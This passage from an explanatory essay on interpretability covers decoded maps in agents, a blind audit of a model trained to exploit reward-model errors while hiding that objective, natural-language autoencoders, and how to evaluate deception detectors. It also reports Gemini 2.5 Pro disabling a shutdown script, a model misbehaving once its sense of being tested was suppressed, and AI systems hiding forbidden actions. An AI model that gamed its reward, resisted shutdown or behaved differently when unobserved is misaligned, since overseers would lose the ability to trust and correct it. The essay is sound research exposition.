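The main weakness is in the interventions. Arghal and colleagues copied activations from runs in which the agent or the goal was in another position. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens for the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is much like showing the model another grid. Changing a single layer had no effect at the tokens from which the probes had decoded the map. The map passes the prediction test to some extent, but the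 researchers haven't shown that the model chooses its moves using the version they decoded.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In these three studies, the researchers already knew what the system was supposed to reach. Searching for an unknown goal is harder. Anthropic practiced this in 2025 with a blind auditing game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

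One team trained a language model to have a hidden objective. In ordinary training, a second network called a reward model often scores the language model's answers in place of a person. The team trained the language model on documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The team then rewarded the language model for exploiting some of these mistakes and trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

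The language model later exploited mistakes it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. A list of separate habits wouldn't have predicted that. The best short description of its behavior was that it did whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

Four other teams, who didn't know any of this, then investigated the model. After some open-ended study, they received an example of one of its 52 odd behaviors and had to explain the cause. Three teams uncovered the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages as an ordinary customer would, did not.

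The successful teams used sparse autoencoder features, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal its goal. People who knew the answer later compared eight techniques and found features and training data the most helpful, although keyword searches worked only for someone who already had an idea of what to look for. Another method was to have the model write as a character other than the Assistant. Such a character had the same knowledge but was less likely to keep it secret, as the persona account would predict.

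The features alone did not identify the objective. A feature that represents reward models' preferences could be active in a model whose goal is to exploit those preferences or in one whose goal is to ignore them. This is the gap between content and attitude that Chalmers describes. The auditors identified the objective by connecting the features to the model's behavior.

An important reason the game was easier than a real audit is that the training data contained unusually clear evidence of the objective. The first team had put the objective into documents that stated the relevant beliefs outright. If a goal formed gradually from many kinds of training, there might be no such documents to find.

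### Something like a thought log

A newer method doesn't need that trail. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers measure how well the pair does with

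score = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Their versions scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means perfect rebuilding and 0 is no better than always using the average activation. When the researchers had AI agents investigate the model from the auditing game, agents with these descriptions found the root cause more effectively than agents using other methods, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

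The descriptions resemble Chalmers's log because sentences can express negation and attitudes, which a list of features can't. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had something like a belief, a fixed idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to its source, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in another language.

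The descriptions in the log aren't reliable, because training rewards them for helping to rebuild an activation, whether or not they are true. Some contain false details about the text the model has just read. The descriptions usually get the theme right, though, and claims that recur over several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. Editing a description can also change the model's behavior. Changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" this way worked about half the time.

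Descriptions are harder to check when they concern something nobody can observe. The method suggested that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check this directly, so they tested whether the descriptions changed as they should. The descriptions mentioned tests more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers made the test conversations more realistic.

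Neurons may also be useful for audits. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a model before and after extra training, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviors. Unlike the descriptions, this comparison requires a copy of the model from before that training.

### Which vocabulary did the explaining?

The four main studies used nearly every kind of description that researchers have proposed as an intermediate level. In most cases, much of what they found can also be put in Marr's or Dennett's terms.

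| Study | What did the explaining | In Marr's terms | In Dennett's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network (2023) | Channels, which are groups of neurons, and behavior | Little loss: later layers use a map of where the cheese is | Some loss: "it thinks the cheese is there" predicts the turn but not why control was partial |
| Sokoban network (2025) | Directions found with probes | Little loss: arrows are the representation, and two-way search is the algorithm | Some loss: "it plans ahead" omits how the plan forms |
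| Grid-world language model (Arghal and colleagues) | Behavior and the geometry that probes recovered | Little loss, but the answer is incomplete: there is a representation without known steps | Little loss: a goal, blurry beliefs and a liking for keys cover most of the behavior |
| Hidden-objective audit (2025) | Training data, features and behavior | Considerable loss: the task is clear, but "why" it does the task depends on its training | Little loss for what the model does, but its origin is missing |

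Marr's terms suit the two small networks best, perhaps because researchers could follow more of what happened inside them. Dennett's terms suit the two language models, especially the audited one, where one belief and one desire accounted for dozens of behaviors that looked unrelated. In the audit, researchers also learned from the training data how the model came to have its objective, which neither scheme was designed to explain.

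### Why beliefs and goals are uncertain together

A short, accurate description in terms of beliefs and desires may not be the only one that fits. Suppose the coin collector from the earlier example has a coin to its left and a stone to its right.

| | It has the positions right | It has them the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the coin | Goes left | Goes right |
| It wants the stone | Goes right | Goes left |

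If the agent goes left, it may want the coin and know where it is, or want the stone and be mistaken about where it is. If we know either the agent's goal or its belief, we can infer the other. If we know neither, we have to infer both from the same step, so uncertainty about one makes us uncertain about the other.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether an AI is lying. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve a goal. To test a detector for this, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and labeling them requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals. The paper argues that these claims are difficult to make at best, and that for current models there may be no single right answer.

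A false statement might come from a model that knows the truth and wants to mislead, or from an honest model with a false belief. Researchers often try to get a model to lie by putting it in a scenario that encourages lying. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can sometimes change what the model appears to believe, so what looks like a lie may be sincere. If the scenario is fictional, the model may also be playing a deceptive character without trying to mislead the person it is talking to.

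An animal or a model can mislead others without having beliefs about them. A dog may whine at the door and then go out and play, leaving its owner with the false belief that it needed to relieve itself. It may have planned this, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly skeptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably responding to the name rather than trying to make Alice believe something.

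Smith and colleagues recommend testing models in closely related situations that change one belief at a time. We would do the same with the coin collector. If we swap the coin and the stone in plain view and the agent changes direction, a fixed habit of going left becomes less likely, though two mistaken beliefs in a row could still explain its steps. Each new situation leaves fewer explanations that fit the agent's behavior.

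Independent evidence about beliefs would help more. Arghal and colleagues wanted their decoded maps to provide that evidence, so it matters a great deal whether the maps were misread. In the auditing game, the people who built the model knew which beliefs they had trained into it, so they could be more confident about its objective than an outside investigator usually can be.

### What two laboratories chose to do

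Researchers can't yet give a full account of a model's beliefs and goals, so they have to decide whether to keep working toward one. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on problems that matter for safety.

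They recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real problem, then trying the simplest methods first. One reason is that they spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations, without learning whether this made the autoencoders more useful. Results on specific tasks were often disappointing. For example, they expected classifiers built from a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. They still consider the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and they cite the hidden-objective audit as a good test of whether researchers understand a model.

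One of their examples shows that simple methods can help separate beliefs from goals without any analysis of features or circuits. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through math problems when it learned that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which could suggest that it wanted to keep running. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they rejected the explanation that it wanted to keep running.

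Another example did require access to activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehavior on a set of Anthropic's tests, but it was also good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The direction concerned the model's belief about its situation, and subtracting it gave some evidence of how the model would behave when it was less sure it was being tested.

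Nanda and colleagues think complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach, though they don't claim it is impossible. They want more researchers to work on nearer problems, but acknowledge that they disagree among themselves about how much open-ended research to give up. They also accept that the most important discoveries might come from research without a measurable task.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the previous year the team moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward research that describes models' thinking "at different levels of abstraction".

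The reasons come largely from newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's reasoning was enough in the Gemini case, but it may reveal less in future. The team now wants to monitor activations for misbehavior that a model doesn't mention.

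Investigators also have more incidents to explain. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation led it to act. In a single investigation, they may need to identify a belief from the model's activations, an event from its prompt and an example from its training data.
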